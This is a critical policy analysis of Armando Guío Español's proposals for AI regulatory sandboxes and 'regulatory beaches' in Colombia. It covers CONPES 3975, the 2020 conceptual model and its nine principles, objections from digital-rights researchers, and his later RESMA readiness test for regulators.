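# Armando Guío Español's proposals for AI regulatory sandboxes in Colombia

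## Guío, Colombia's AI policy and the idea of a regulatory sandbox

In 2020 the office of Colombia's president issued a paper titled "Conceptual model for the design of regulatory sandboxes and beaches in artificial intelligence" (the 2020 model). Armando Guío Español, a Colombian lawyer and policy adviser, wrote it with support from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America. He proposed that Colombia's regulators let companies test artificial intelligence (AI) products under supervision for a limited time, instead of drafting fixed rules for AI straight away. The regulators would observe the results, then write or change rules. This kind of supervised trial space is called a regulatory sandbox. A regulatory beach is a wider and longer sandbox that includes more firms.

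The proposal is part of a broader view of how poorer countries should regulate. *The Colombian Case*, an article Guío wrote with Muñoz and Uribe, argued that developing countries are under pressure to regulate AI and should respond according to their own needs, without adopting rules that hold back their economies.

Guío came to the subject as a government adviser. According to the OECD's author page *Armando Guio-Espanol*, he designed Colombia's first AI strategy, led the work on its AI ethics framework, and has advised the Brazilian authorities on a sandbox for generative AI. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, but a citation by Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, supports part of this one. It lists Guío first among the four authors credited with the ethics framework, which the presidency published in 2021. He also worked as a consultant for CAF, where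 he led the design of a governmental council on AI, according to the older page *Armando Guio Español* from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's institute for the study of the internet and society. Guío is an affiliate of the center.

He is now executive director of the Global Network of Internet & Society Centers, a coalition of more than 100 academic institutions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page *Armando Guio Español*. *Against the Odds* (Guio Español, 2025) looks back on eight years of AI policymaking in Latin America, including his time working with the Colombian president. He has remained interested in sandboxes throughout. The most recent article on the Baker Institute's page *Armando Guio Español*, dated May 2026, recommends them as an area for US-Mexico cooperation.

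### Where sandboxes came from

Regulators borrowed the term "sandbox" from programmers, who use it for an isolated environment where they can run untested code without damaging anything else. Programmers had taken it from the children's play area. Moraes traces this history in *After all, what are Regulatory Sandboxes?*, a review of more than 40 publications that together examine over 100 regulatory sandboxes. He observes that "safe" took on a broader meaning when regulators adopted the term. A regulatory sandbox gives innovators some relief from the rules, but it also needs to protect customers and bystanders from the innovators, since otherwise it is just deregulation for a selected few.

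Financial regulators built the first regulatory sandboxes. Guío Español (2021) credits the authorities of the United Kingdom and Singapore with introducing them around 2015. His paper, *Sandbox Regulatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Chile*, is a discussion paper that CAF commissioned for Chile's economy ministry, and it also summarises his Colombian work from 2020. In November 2015 the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published one of the earliest definitions, describing a sandbox as a "safe space" where businesses can test innovative products, services, business models and ways of delivering them without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences.

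Under that definition, a firm in a British-style sandbox is still regulated, and its relief is temporary and partial. The word "all" means that some consequences apply from the first day, and "immediately" means that others may follow when the test is over.

Guío explains the use of sandboxes in finance by first pointing to the sector's many rules, which exist to protect consumers and keep markets stable and which drew new attention after the 2008 crisis. Technology companies then introduced products the rules had not foreseen, such as digital wallets that customers could open on a phone in seconds, loans from firms that were not banks, and payment by QR code. Many of these products conflicted with requirements that were decades old, but they could also bring people without bank accounts into the financial system, which governments wanted. A ban would have lost that benefit, while leaving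 the companies alone risked money laundering, hasty lending and, at worst, another financial crisis. A controlled trial seemed to offer a way to allow the products while limiting those risks.

This history is plausible, though it also shows how well sandboxes suited finance. A financial supervisor typically has a thick rulebook, a licence to grant or withhold, and a fairly clear idea of which firms it supervises. None of this was true of AI in 2020. Companies in every sector used it, and countries had barely begun to write rules specifically for it. Guío replies that older laws on data protection, consumer rights and competition already applied to AI, so regulators had plenty to experiment with before anyone passed an AI statute.

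Guío turned to Germany's economics ministry for a definition that did not depend on finance. In a 2019 handbook, the ministry described a sandbox as a time-limited test zone, possible only where existing law leaves some leeway, and set up partly for "regulatory discovery", meaning what legislators can learn from the trial. Guío stressed this last point, writing that the authority tests the regulation in a sandbox, rather than the invention as it would in a technology test bed.

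### Exemption and advice

Regulators run two rather different things under the one name.

In an exemption-granting sandbox, the regulator suspends or relaxes particular rules for the participants. If a lender in Cali wanted to approve small loans with a machine-learning model, but a rule required a human officer to sign off on each one, the regulator could lift that rule for twelve months, for this lender and at most 500 borrowers, and leave every other rule in place. At the end of the year, the regulator would know how such loans turn out without the signature, which would have been hard to learn while the rule applied to everyone.

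In an advisory sandbox, every rule stays in force. For example, a hospital might want to use patients' records to predict who will miss an appointment. Officials from the data protection authority would meet the developers once a month, tell them which data to leave out, and help them explain the system to patients. The hospital would have to obey data protection law throughout, but the officials would help it work out what the law requires for a system that legislators never had in mind.

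Singapore's financial sandbox grants exemptions. Guío's example is Kristal, an investment firm that used it to test software with real customers. The software learns from investors' decisions and recommends portfolios. Colombia also had an exemption-granting sandbox slightly before the 2020 model. In May 2020 the country's communications regulator, the CRC, set the conditions for temporarily exempting telecommunications and postal operators from some or all of its own rules, as TVyVideo reported in *CRC begins implementation of the first regulatory sandbox*. Norway's data protection authority offers the advisory kind. It takes in AI projects for three to six months, agrees an individual plan with each, helps assess privacy risks and may carry out an informal inspection.

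The choice between a sandbox that suspends rules and one that offers advice depends partly on the regulator's legal power. A regulator can suspend a rule only if the law allows it. Guío Español said this depends on legal rank, so an experiment with the content of a statute needs permission from another statute, not just a decree or circular. Agencies have more freedom with the technical rules they write themselves and with how they interpret vague rules. An advisory sandbox is easier to open because giving advice requires much less authority.

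Read strictly, the British definition of a sandbox excludes advisory sandboxes, because their participants face all the normal consequences from the start. Guío's own distinctions do not fully justify the name either. He contrasted sandboxes with innovation hubs, which are contact points where companies can put questions to a regulator. Hubs clarify how a rule applies without testing the rule, and they are open to everyone, whereas a sandbox admits a limited number of participants. Norway's scheme looks more like a hub by the first criterion, but it meets the second criterion for a sandbox, and Guío counted it as one.

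Guío was not the only one to use the term loosely. Moraes quotes two definitions from 2020. The OECD's describes a "limited form of regulatory waiver or flexibility", while the one from Business at OECD, which represents companies there, describes firms testing new uses of data "while receiving regulatory guidance". Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC) enforces data protection, consumer and competition law. Its *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI projects* (2021) states that there is "no single concept of sandbox". So a government's announcement of an AI sandbox does not by itself show whether any company will be exempt from any rule.

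### The 2019 policy

The idea of a regulatory sandbox entered Colombian AI policy before the 2020 model did. On 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque, the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) approved the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*, a national plan for digital technology and AI usually called CONPES 3975. CONPES papers direct the work of government bodies but are not laws.

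The council was much more worried about too little AI than about too much. Colombia had slipped from 49th place in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in a world ranking of digital competitiveness. In a 2017 technology ministry survey of 3,011 firms, about 88 percent did not use AI. The council therefore set out fourteen principles for developing the technology, the first of which was that Colombia should become a laboratory for creating its own AI market. The principles also covered ethics, inclusion and citizens' rights, and the council acknowledged that AI might deepen inequality, but its priority was to get a market started.

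The council's third principle was that any rule affecting the development of AI in Colombia must come with evidence that the state needs to intervene, so that the rule does not unjustifiably limit a competitive market. The council also wanted this approach to encourage cost-benefit analysis of new rules and administrative measures. The principle places the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate, so an official who suspects that a product is harmful but cannot yet show it would struggle to justify a rule. The council did not require similar evidence that leaving a product unregulated was safe.

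The fourth principle was regulatory experimentation. Under it, Colombia should adopt new models of regulation that would let regulators learn about the latest technologies and entrepreneurs try new business models, alongside risk-based oversight. The council did not explain how this principle related to the previous one, but they fit together because agencies that may not intervene without evidence need a way to produce it, such as a supervised trial.

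Two concrete tasks followed, both for the presidency:

- From January 2020 to December 2021 it was to coordinate the creation of sandbox-type test environments in sectors especially sensitive to regulation, such as financial, health, agricultural and government technology.
- From January 2020 to December 2022 it was to plan technical assistance for supervisory agencies that wanted to set up test environments for AI, and to help them settle the objectives, minimum requirements and ways of taking part. Here the council named both sandboxes and "regulatory beaches".

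The 2020 model looks very much like a product of the second task, since it came from the same institution, within the period, and dealt with the same pair of instruments. The "first AI strategy" that the OECD credits to Guío is probably this policy, in which case he contributed to both the task and the model. Of the plan's total cost of about 121,619 million pesos, the council allotted the presidency only 1,884 million, roughly half a million US dollars at the time, for all of its tasks under the plan.

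### Who wrote the model, and what force it had

The records differ on who wrote the model. In the bibliography of his Chilean paper, Guío Español lists it as his own work, dated August 2020. The government issued general rules for sandboxes in December 2021 through the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 1732 de 2021* (2021). The decree's preamble names the Presidential Advisory Office for Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation as the body that drew up the model, under an agreement with the Corporación Andina de Fomento, the original name of CAF. That passage does not mention Guío.

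The two accounts are compatible. Consultants routinely write papers that governments issue as their own, and in the Chilean paper Guío wrote that the Colombian government had produced the guide with CAF's support, while citing himself as its author in the same passage. The preamble is also not fully reliable, since it dates the 2019 policy to 2020. It seems most likely that Guío wrote the model, the presidential office issued it and CAF supported the work. How much officials changed his draft is unknown.

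The exact date has to be inferred. The presidency kept the file in the consultation documents section of its website, under a name that begins "consulta-200820". The digits give 20 August 2020 whether read day first or year first, which agrees with the month in Guío's bibliography. The presidency probably posted the text for public comment that day. The text was online by early November, because officials cited the same file in the first draft of the data protection authority's own scheme, SIC's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2020).

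The model was a discussion document with no legal force. It did not oblige any agency to open a sandbox or give any company a right to an exemption. Binding rules required a statute, which Congress passed later in 2020, and then the decree of December 2021. The Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo acknowledged building its proposal for the decree on the model. The decree's definition of a sandbox also matches, almost word for word, the Spanish version of the British regulator's definition that Guío had printed in his Chilean paper four months earlier.

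## What the 2020 model proposed: sandboxes, beaches and nine principles

The text of the 2020 model is hard to obtain, so any account of it has to rest on later descriptions. The fullest is the Chilean paper of August 2021, in which Guío Español lists the model's principles and explains some of the thinking behind them. Muñoz and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, describe its foreign sources and its regulatory beaches. A line in the preamble to the 2021 decree, available from Función Pública, Colombia's civil service department, describes the model as presenting the general design of a regulatory sandbox. Guío Español wrote or co-wrote the first two sources, and both recommend sandboxes. They are good evidence of what he proposed but weaker evidence of how far the model worked out the details.

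### Three financial sandboxes

According to Muñoz and colleagues, the model drew on the sandboxes of the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia, comparing their objectives, eligibility criteria, time and costs, and tools. They do not reproduce the comparison, but Guio Español (2025) compares the same three countries under the same four headings in *Data and Digital Governance*, slides for a talk in Saint Lucia. He probably took the comparison from the model, though he may have revised it.

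| | United Kingdom | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | More competition in consumers' interest, through support for innovation | A smarter financial centre, through new technology | Innovation that benefits investors and consumers, under suitable and effective rules |
| Eligibility | Innovative, good for consumers, ready for testing | New use of technology, good for consumers or industry, intended for Singapore | Certain products and services only, with limits on types of client and their exposure |
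| Time and costs | Limited period, free | Limited period, free | Twelve months, with fees for application and review |
| Tools | Restricted authorisation, exceptions, certain rules not applied | Certain rules relaxed case by case | Exceptions to the licence |

All three are financial sandboxes that grant exemptions. The first three rows transfer to AI fairly easily, since any agency can decide what a trial is for, who may enter and how long it lasts. The tools are harder to transfer because several depend on a licence. A company that sells software for sorting job applications usually doesn't need one, so the regulator would have to find some other rule to relax.

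### Fixed purposes, changeable means

Companies normally ask how a new product can comply with an existing rule. In the 2020 model, as Guío Español describes it, the regulator asks whether the product can still achieve the rule's purpose, such as protecting consumers or the market, if the company follows different procedures from those the rule requires.

In the example of the lender in Cali, the signature rule might exist to stop people taking on debts they cannot repay. If so, the regulator would write down that purpose and choose a way to measure it, such as the share of borrowers three months behind on their payments. It would then lift the requirement for the trial and compare the results with those for similar loans that officers had signed. If the borrowers in the trial did no worse, the regulator could consider accepting another way of protecting them in place of the signature.

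But many rules have several purposes. An officer's signature also gives a rejected borrower a person who has to answer for the decision, and repayment figures would not show the loss of that accountability. So whoever states the rule's purpose at the start largely determines the result.

Guío maintains that these experiments never put a fundamental right in doubt, only the means of complying with it. This is less reassuring in data protection, where the right and the means are often hard to separate. Asking for a person's consent is a procedure, but it also gives her the chance to refuse, which is a large part of the right.

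### How far the law lets a regulator go

Guío Español accepts that a lower-ranking norm cannot suspend a higher one, and looks for room inside that limit. Besides the rules an agency writes itself and the vague ones it can reinterpret, he finds some in two places:

- **Express permission.** German legislators put experimentation clauses into some laws. In Colombia, Decree 1234 of 2020 lets the financial supervisor set a specific framework for a technology on trial and choose which requirements to relax.
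- **Enforcement.** An agency may be able to postpone or soften a sanction.

On enforcement, Guío relies on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described in 2013 how US agencies often delay or moderate regulatory action for policy reasons. For example, if Congress has told an agency both to punish breaches of consumer law and to protect the market, the agency might enforce the law but avoid a penalty that would drive several sellers out of business and raise prices.

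Such discretion is the weakest basis for an experiment. Guío notes that it depends on the laws governing the agency, so a Colombian official would have to find a basis for it in Colombian law. It also comes close to evading the limit on rank. Norway's data protection authority cannot exempt anyone from the law, but it has said it does not intend to take corrective measures against organisations while they are in its sandbox. Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a study for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, points out that this could have the same effect as an exemption.

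Camacho Gutiérrez reports that France's data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" but not a "regulatory sandbox", because the law on personal data does not allow it to remove legal constraints, even temporarily. Guío had counted the scheme as a regulatory sandbox in 2021.

### The nine principles

The model included nine principles for designing and running an AI sandbox. Guío Español presents them as a novelty, but he explains only regulatory humility at any length. For the other eight, the demands on a regulator have to be inferred from their names and from the rest of his paper. Five are fairly simple:

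- **Adaptability and mobility of regulation.** The agency would need a way to amend a rule soon after a trial revealed a problem. This is much easier with a circular than with a statute.
- **Collaboration and trust.** Officials and companies would have to share information during the trial, including bad news. Few companies will report their own failures if they expect a fine for each one.
- **A multidisciplinary approach.** Engineers, economists and specialists in the relevant sector would work alongside the lawyers. India's insurance regulator, one of Guío's later examples, has a sandbox committee that includes academics and representatives of several sectors.
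- **Cost-benefit analysis of technologies and their regulation.** The agency would weigh the product as well as the rule. That is more balanced than the 2019 policy, which demanded evidence only from those who wanted to regulate.
- **Balance and attraction of investment.** The balance is presumably between protecting the public and attracting capital. It is an awkward duty for a supervisor, who sometimes has to turn investors away.

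**Regulatory humility** comes from a 2015 speech by Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission. She used the Greek myth of Procrustes, who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed, to argue that regulators should resist the urge to oversimplify. She also said they should recognise the fundamental limits of regulation, act first where consumers are suffering real harm, and use the right tools. For Guío, this means a change of culture in which regulators test, learn and are sometimes wrong.

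Before the trial, a humble regulator would need to write down what it did not know and which results would change its mind. It would then have to accept those results, whether they showed that an old rule was useless or that AI needed a new one. It would also have to publish its failures, which is hard for officials whose ministers may punish them for mistakes.

Humility is a problematic reason for lighter regulation, because a regulator that does not know whether a product is harmful does not know whether it is safe either. Ohlhausen's advice to act first on real harm works best when people notice the harm and complain. If a hiring program ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, the women who miss out may never find out why. A sandbox could catch this, but only if officials looked for it, which would require a fairly intrusive regulator.

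**A professionalised bureaucracy with fewer information asymmetries** is the principle meant to narrow the gap between what a company knows about its product and what the regulator knows. Muñoz and colleagues use Colombia's financial sandbox to show how a sandbox might do this. Its first project was to let financial institutions test traceable deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency exchanges, so that officials could see how the exchanges operated.

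The example has little to do with AI, and officials would need more for an AI trial: the test data, the error rates for different groups of people, and staff able to check both. Without such staff, the agency would mostly rely on the company's own account of its product, and the gap would remain. The two halves of this principle therefore depend on each other, since an agency gains little from access to information it cannot interpret.

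**Merit-based and transparent selection** would require the agency to publish its criteria, apply them to every applicant and explain its choices, because participants may receive legal relief that their competitors do not. Camacho Gutiérrez cites a 2008 opinion by Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, who accepted that experimental legislation inevitably discriminates. Maduro considered it compatible with equal treatment only if, among other conditions, the measure is temporary and objective criteria determine who falls under it. His opinion has no force in Colombia, but it gives examples of what the principle could require.

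It is less clear what should count as merit. If the agency picks the companies with the best products and the most careful engineers, it will learn how the technology performs under the best conditions, but the eventual rule will apply to every company. An ordinary company with an ordinary product might teach the agency more, though it would be hard to defend as the winner of a competition.

**Regulatory experimentation and a state of constant testing** is the last principle. Each sandbox ends after a fixed period, so "constant" must refer to the regulator's attitude to its rules. The regulator would treat them as provisional, measure their effects and run another trial when technology changed. Elsewhere, Guío criticises laws with built-in expiry dates for the uncertainty they can create. A company deciding on a ten-year investment would have similar reasons to worry about rules under constant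 test.

The model also proposed a coordinating body called the Mesa Sandbox (sandbox roundtable). An app that diagnoses illness from patients' records concerns both health and data protection officials, and regulatory relief granted by one agency does not bind the other. Guío Español reports that the government considered setting up such a body within its National Competitiveness System to bring together the separate efforts of financial, commercial and telecommunications supervisors and involve the private sector. Kenya's financial sandbox has a committee that reviews applications, oversees testing and consults other regulators. In Guío Español's proposal, the Mesa would coordinate and facilitate, but he mentions no power to overrule an agency that refuses to take part.

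### Sandboxes and their neighbours

Guío Español distinguishes the sandbox from several similar tools so that the term doesn't cover every kind of experiment. In policy prototyping, a government tries out a small, inexpensive version of a rule that is still under discussion, whereas a sandbox deals with rules already in force. Muñoz and colleagues describe a form of prototyping in which companies simulate applying a draft law to one of their AI systems. They recommend it as a next step for Colombia and also want civil society to comment on the results. The distinction is less clear when a regulator lifts a rule and puts a trial rule in its place, because it is then testing a draft on real customers.

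A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, so legislators have to decide again whether they want it. Until then, the law applies unchanged, and officials do not work with companies to adjust it. Guío Español warns that legislators may regulate too early because the law is only temporary, and that a law that turns out to be necessary may lapse.

In an innovation test bed, the authority helps direct the development of the technology itself. Guío says a sandbox can operate within a test bed, and one of his examples shows how similar the two can be. He lists Hamburg's four-year trial of automated electric minibuses as a sandbox, but the trial was set up to find out how such vehicles could carry passengers safely on city streets, which is a question about the technology at least as much as about the law.

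The remaining neighbour is the innovation hub, where officials answer companies' questions without testing any rule.

### What is a regulatory beach?

Muñoz and colleagues, citing a 2020 document from the presidential office, write that a regulatory beach admits more companies and sectors than a sandbox, lasts more than one year, and aims to solve industry-wide problems and gather feedback that goes beyond particular innovations. If the lender's trial were a beach, it might include banks, online lenders and shops that sell on credit, and the regulator would ask how automated lending should work in general.

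Yet the same authors write of "regulatory beaches or innovation hubs", as if the two were the same. They differ under the Chilean paper's definitions, because a beach is an enlarged sandbox for experimenting with rules, while a hub is a place to ask about them.

The Chilean paper has its own entry for the beach, which may explain the confusion. Guío Español takes his description from a 2018 speech by Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. She describes a regulator that watches from a distance, steps in to stop violations and answers questions about how the rules apply, but does not take part in every creative decision. A hub also answers such questions. Guío Español adds that the authority does not select participants, but lets a much broader sector experiment with a regulation and supervises everyone involved.

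A trial's length does not reliably show whether it is a sandbox or a beach. Colombia's financial sandbox lets companies test for two years, according to Muñoz and colleagues, and the Hamburg trial was due to last four. Both exceed the one-year mark but are still called sandboxes. The number of participants is a better guide, but neither account gives a threshold.

More important, it is unclear whether companies on a beach would be exempt from any rules. Peirce's regulator stops violations when they happen, which suggests that the rules remain in force, whereas an enlarged version of the British or Singaporean sandbox would relax some of them. If a regulator relaxed a rule for an entire sector, it would have no companies under the old rule for comparison, and many more customers would be exposed if the experiment went badly. Merit-based selection would also no longer apply, since every company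 would be admitted.

Colombia had not opened a regulatory beach by May 2021, but Muñoz and colleagues judged at the time that a beach had more potential for economic development than a sandbox. An agency that wanted to open a beach would first have had to choose one of these versions.

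## The argument for experiments before fixed rules, and the objections

In a May 2021 article in *Global Policy*, Victor Manuel Muñoz and colleagues made the fullest case for experimenting before writing fixed rules. They were judging their own government's policy. Muñoz headed the presidency's administrative department and had led the national AI policy, and Elena Tamayo Uribe advised the presidency on AI. Guío was by then advising international organisations, but he had led the design of the AI strategy. Their argument may still be right, but showing that the policy succeeded requires stronger evidence than their own account.

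The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI poses serious risks to developing countries, so their governments have to act.
2. AI is autonomous, opaque, developed in many places at once and always changing, and these features defeat traditional rules.
3. Rules copied from rich countries burden small local firms, while home-made rules may drive large foreign companies away.
4. Self-regulation leaves the state uninformed, and companies have little reason to restrain themselves.
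5. Supervised trials protect people and teach regulators at the same time.
6. Therefore, developing countries should run supervised trials before they write fixed rules for AI.

The authors worry most about disinformation, unequal access to AI and imported surveillance modelled on China's social credit system, and it is hard to dispute that these risks are real. They report that 39 percent of Mexicans and 32 percent of Chileans trusted social media in 2019, against a world average of 23 percent. But a sandbox is an odd way to address these risks, since someone who uses AI to write fake news will not apply to a regulator for a supervised trial. The authors also concede that Colombia had not yet decided which risks mattered most.

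### Does AI defeat ordinary rules?

Muñoz and colleagues define traditional regulation as a two-sided relationship in which the state controls companies, either by setting requirements in advance or by imposing penalties afterwards. They think each of AI's four features makes this control harder. When a system acts by itself, say by writing a false news story, it is hard to establish who caused the harm and therefore whom to penalize. Opacity makes it hard to set requirements in advance, because officials do not know exactly what they are regulating. Development teams work in several countries, mostly rich ones, where Colombian officials have no authority. And AI changes so fast that a rule may soon be out of date.

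These difficulties are real for a rule that tells engineers how to build a system, but much less serious for a rule about results. A legislature can hold a lender liable for the harm its software does, whoever wrote the code and however it works, much as a dog's owner is liable for a bite. Legislators don't need to know anything about neural networks to forbid the lender to reject women more often than equally qualified men. It also matters little that the developers live in California if the lender is in Colombia.

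Oddly, the article seems to support this view. It later recommends rules for particular sectors, citing a New York City bill that would require sellers of automated hiring tools to audit them for bias every year. It also calls for a Colombian AI standard that prioritizes a technology's effects over the technology itself. Neither measure needs a sandbox first. Camacho Gutiérrez reports a related complaint by the researcher Walter Johnson, who thinks that enthusiasm for sandboxes leads governments to overlook audits, impact assessments and duties of due diligence.

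The best reply is that someone has to decide the details of a duty about results, such as how large a gap between men and women should count as discrimination, over how many loans, and who should measure it. A supervised trial could help answer these questions. That is a reason to run trials alongside the duty, but not to delay it.

The point about constant change is stronger, because lawmaking is slow. In *Entornos regulatorios de prueba en economías en desarrollo*, a report for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), Guio (2025) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which would not take effect until 2025. The final text covers general-purpose models, contrary to his claim that the Act ignores generative AI, but legislators did have to rewrite the bill to include them. Change also makes trials less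 useful, because the company may replace the model that the regulator is studying before a twelve-month test ends.

### "Wait and see" and "test and learn"

The argument also has a logical gap. A sandbox relaxes or explains existing rules, so if traditional rules cannot apply to AI, a sandbox has no rules to relax or explain.

Guío Español fixed this in his Chilean paper three months later. He took three approaches from an OECD report of June 2021: "wait and see", where a government holds off until it knows more; "test and learn", where it tries out different options; and outright prohibition. He thought Chile should wait a little longer before passing a law specifically on AI, and rely on self-regulation and ethical guidance until then. He saw little value in waiting to address older laws that already applied to AI, so he thought regulators should test and learn there. They would learn from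 the trials which old rules to adapt, and where those rules were insufficient and Chile needed an AI law.

This is a better argument, because officials can name the law they are testing. But if consumer law already governs a chatbot that misleads customers, traditional regulation has not failed. Where no existing law covers a harm, there is no rule to test and no new law, because the government is waiting to legislate. That leaves ethical guidance and self-regulation, and Guío and his co-authors had called self-regulation unviable in May.

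### Small markets and large companies

Muñoz and colleagues think a developing country loses whichever rules it picks. If it copies the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, small AI firms have to bear the costs and become less competitive. If it writes its own rules, large technology companies may prefer to leave, though they would not leave the United States or the EU because those markets are too big.

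The authors give no figures for the costs and no example of a company leaving. Their own numbers suggest that companies would hesitate to leave, since eight of the ten countries with the most Facebook users are in the developing world, and 70 percent of Facebook's monthly users live in Africa and Asia. Colombia probably has too few users to bargain with companies as India can. The natural remedy is for small countries to act together, and the authors do recommend a common AI standard for Latin America.

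Sandboxes could make the bargaining problem worse. Camacho Gutiérrez cites the scholar D. Ahern's warning that countries may compete for investment by offering sandboxes, and that companies will then pick the one with the most lenient conditions. Exemptions also help only the small local firms admitted to a sandbox, while those the regulator turns away still bear the full cost of the rule.

### Self-regulation and influence

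The case against self-regulation is the most convincing part of the article. Muñoz and colleagues admit that companies know their products well and can change their own rules quickly. They mention that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon refused to sell facial recognition technology to the police. But restraint can cost a company sales, and governments lack the information companies have. Foreign companies also tend to consider the effects on people in their home country, which may be quite different from those in Colombia.

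But companies bring the same motives into a sandbox. A participant wants its product to succeed and meets the officials regularly. Camacho Gutiérrez cites a 2020 paper for a European Parliament committee which warned that regulators might fall under the undue influence of the companies they supervise, and that customised rules for a few innovators could harm competition.

One of Guio's cases looks rather like this, though he does not present it that way. In Bermuda, a company suggested an energy sandbox to suit a business model it had developed. The expected beneficiary is a Swedish developer's 40-megawatt wave-power park. Participants supplied most of the technical knowledge, and the effects so far seem limited to one business model.

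A defender of sandboxes can answer that companies lobby regulators anyway, and that a formal trial at least makes the contact public. This is a good answer if the regulator publishes its selection criteria, the exemptions it grants and the results.

### Who protects the people in the trial?

A sandbox improves protection for customers when it adds supervision to a product already on sale, but if a rule was keeping the product off the market, the regulator exposes them to a new risk by letting it in. Muñoz and colleagues do not separate these cases, and their evidence is mostly about what Colombia's financial and privacy sandboxes were meant to do.

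Camacho Gutiérrez, writing for Derechos Digitales, draws on the legal scholars Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger to list the risks of sandboxes. Companies in sandboxes do not usually obtain informed consent from the people on whom they test a product. A regulator's promise not to punish a participant does not help a customer who has lost money and needs compensation. Customers may also mistake admission to a sandbox for official approval. Guío reports a similar worry that a product will look safe because it was tested in finance, and that people will then adopt it uncritically in other areas of life. The researchers Brown and Piroska call this "risk-washing".

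The law can protect people while an AI system is being tested in a sandbox. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Guío Español summarises it, kept participants liable for harm to third parties. It also required them to deal with any significant risk immediately or stop testing until they had. Spain's 2023 decree on its AI sandbox likewise makes participants liable for damage, but it was the only one of the four European schemes Camacho Gutiérrez compared that had public information on liability. These protections rely on liability and the power to stop a test, which are traditional rules, and the argument for experimenting first was that traditional rules do not work on AI.

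### Equality and legal certainty

Legal certainty means people can find out in advance what the law requires of them. If an agency relaxes a rule for five lenders, their competitors and any customer deciding whether to sue need to know which rule, for whom and until when. Camacho Gutiérrez warns that the rules of a trial may not be fully public. Among her European cases, only Spain set out in a legal instrument why a sandbox was necessary and proportionate. The United Kingdom's original proposal came from an expert adviser to the government, who justified it in two paragraphs.

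Equality is a related problem because a company that launches a new product outside the sandbox may face much harsher conditions than a rival inside it. The time limits and objective criteria that Maduro required reduce this unfairness but cannot remove it.

Supporters also say that sandboxes increase certainty by telling companies where they stand. They do so during the trial, but Kenya's capital markets authority does not guarantee that participants may operate afterwards.

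Guío acknowledges that developing countries have spent decades trying to establish that everyone must obey the rules, and that sandboxes require their officials to start experimenting with some of those rules. He treats this as a cultural obstacle that regulators should overcome, but it is also a reason for caution. Where well-connected firms already escape the rules, an official procedure for exempting firms needs strong safeguards.

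### Can a weak regulator learn anything?

The ECLAC report is Guío's answer to the worry that some regulators lack the staff to interpret a trial. GIZ, the German development agency, requested and paid for it. Guio interviewed officials who had worked on sandboxes in Bermuda, Brazil, Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia, and collected more than 60 documents. He asked what each sandbox was for, what staff and money it had, what had gone wrong, what the officials had learned and what they would recommend to others. The four countries besides Colombia show how much the projects varied:

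| Country | Regulator and subject | Preparation and staff | Results at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | Government; renewable energy | A year and a half of planning | Not yet past the implementation stage |
| Brazil | Data protection authority; machine learning and generative AI | A technology team supported by lawyers; a year of development | Still debating how to relax the rules |
| Kenya | Capital markets authority; investment products and services | A few officials working on it constantly | Prompted thinking about reforms in the sector |
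| Malaysia | Central bank; financial technology | A small unit of young professionals, working with experienced policymakers | Helped the bank to change legislation and widen its powers |

The officials were describing their own projects, which is a weakness. Guío also chose cases with enough documentation to show they were more than announcements, because many governments had announced sandboxes and never opened them. That was sensible if he wanted lessons about design, but the sample leaves out the most complete failures.

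Guío sets mostly practical conditions for a sandbox to succeed. It needs a wider innovation policy behind it, or other officials will resist it. It should address a question of national importance, and a small team of lawyers and technical experts should run it together. Partners such as development banks and universities can help, though Guío could not determine how much of their knowledge stayed with the regulators. Sandboxes also require patience, since some of the financial ones took more than two years to produce their first results.

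From these lessons he built a readiness test, the Regulatory Sandbox Maturity Assessment (RESMA). It has five dimensions:

1. **Policy framework.** Does the country have a policy that supports regulatory experiments, and what is it for?
2. **Regulatory questions.** Which innovation and which rule will the sandbox test, and does the authority have the power to try another approach?
3. **Resources.** Are there staff, money and partners, and has another country already run a similar trial?
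4. **Working method.** Has the authority settled how to select participants, follow their work and report the results?
5. **Influence on policy.** Can the authority work with other decision-makers to change rules afterwards?

A regulator without a policy and a clear question is at level A and should start with something simpler than a sandbox, such as an innovation hub. At level B, it has both but still has to build up its resources and method. At level C, it is ready to open a sandbox, even if its trials will take time to influence policy.

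Guío illustrates the test with an imaginary health authority that wants to try generative AI for diagnosis. The rule in question requires hospitals to get patients' permission even to use anonymised results. The authority has two people to work with participants, so it admits only two companies. The limit is sensible, and it shows how few products a small agency can study.

The example also shows that the test is easy to pass. The authority says it has the internal capacity to follow this kind of innovation because it has created a shared information repository. A repository is useful, but nobody can use it to tell whether a diagnosis is wrong. No question covers how the authority will obtain patients' consent to the trial, compensate them for harm or stop the trial if it becomes dangerous, so a regulator could reach level C without considering the main objections from Derechos Digitales.

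RESMA also changes the original argument. In 2021, Muñoz and colleagues recommended sandboxes partly because regulators did not understand AI. Guío now says that regulators should understand a technology well enough to ask a precise legal question before they open a sandbox, and that other tools may suit them better if they only want to learn about it. This position is more careful, but it removes much of the reason for recommending sandboxes to the least prepared regulators.

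### Do sandboxes produce better rules?

The number of sandboxes worldwide shows that regulators like the idea. Guío himself describes sandboxes as fashionable and warns of "fatigue" with them if countries open them carelessly.

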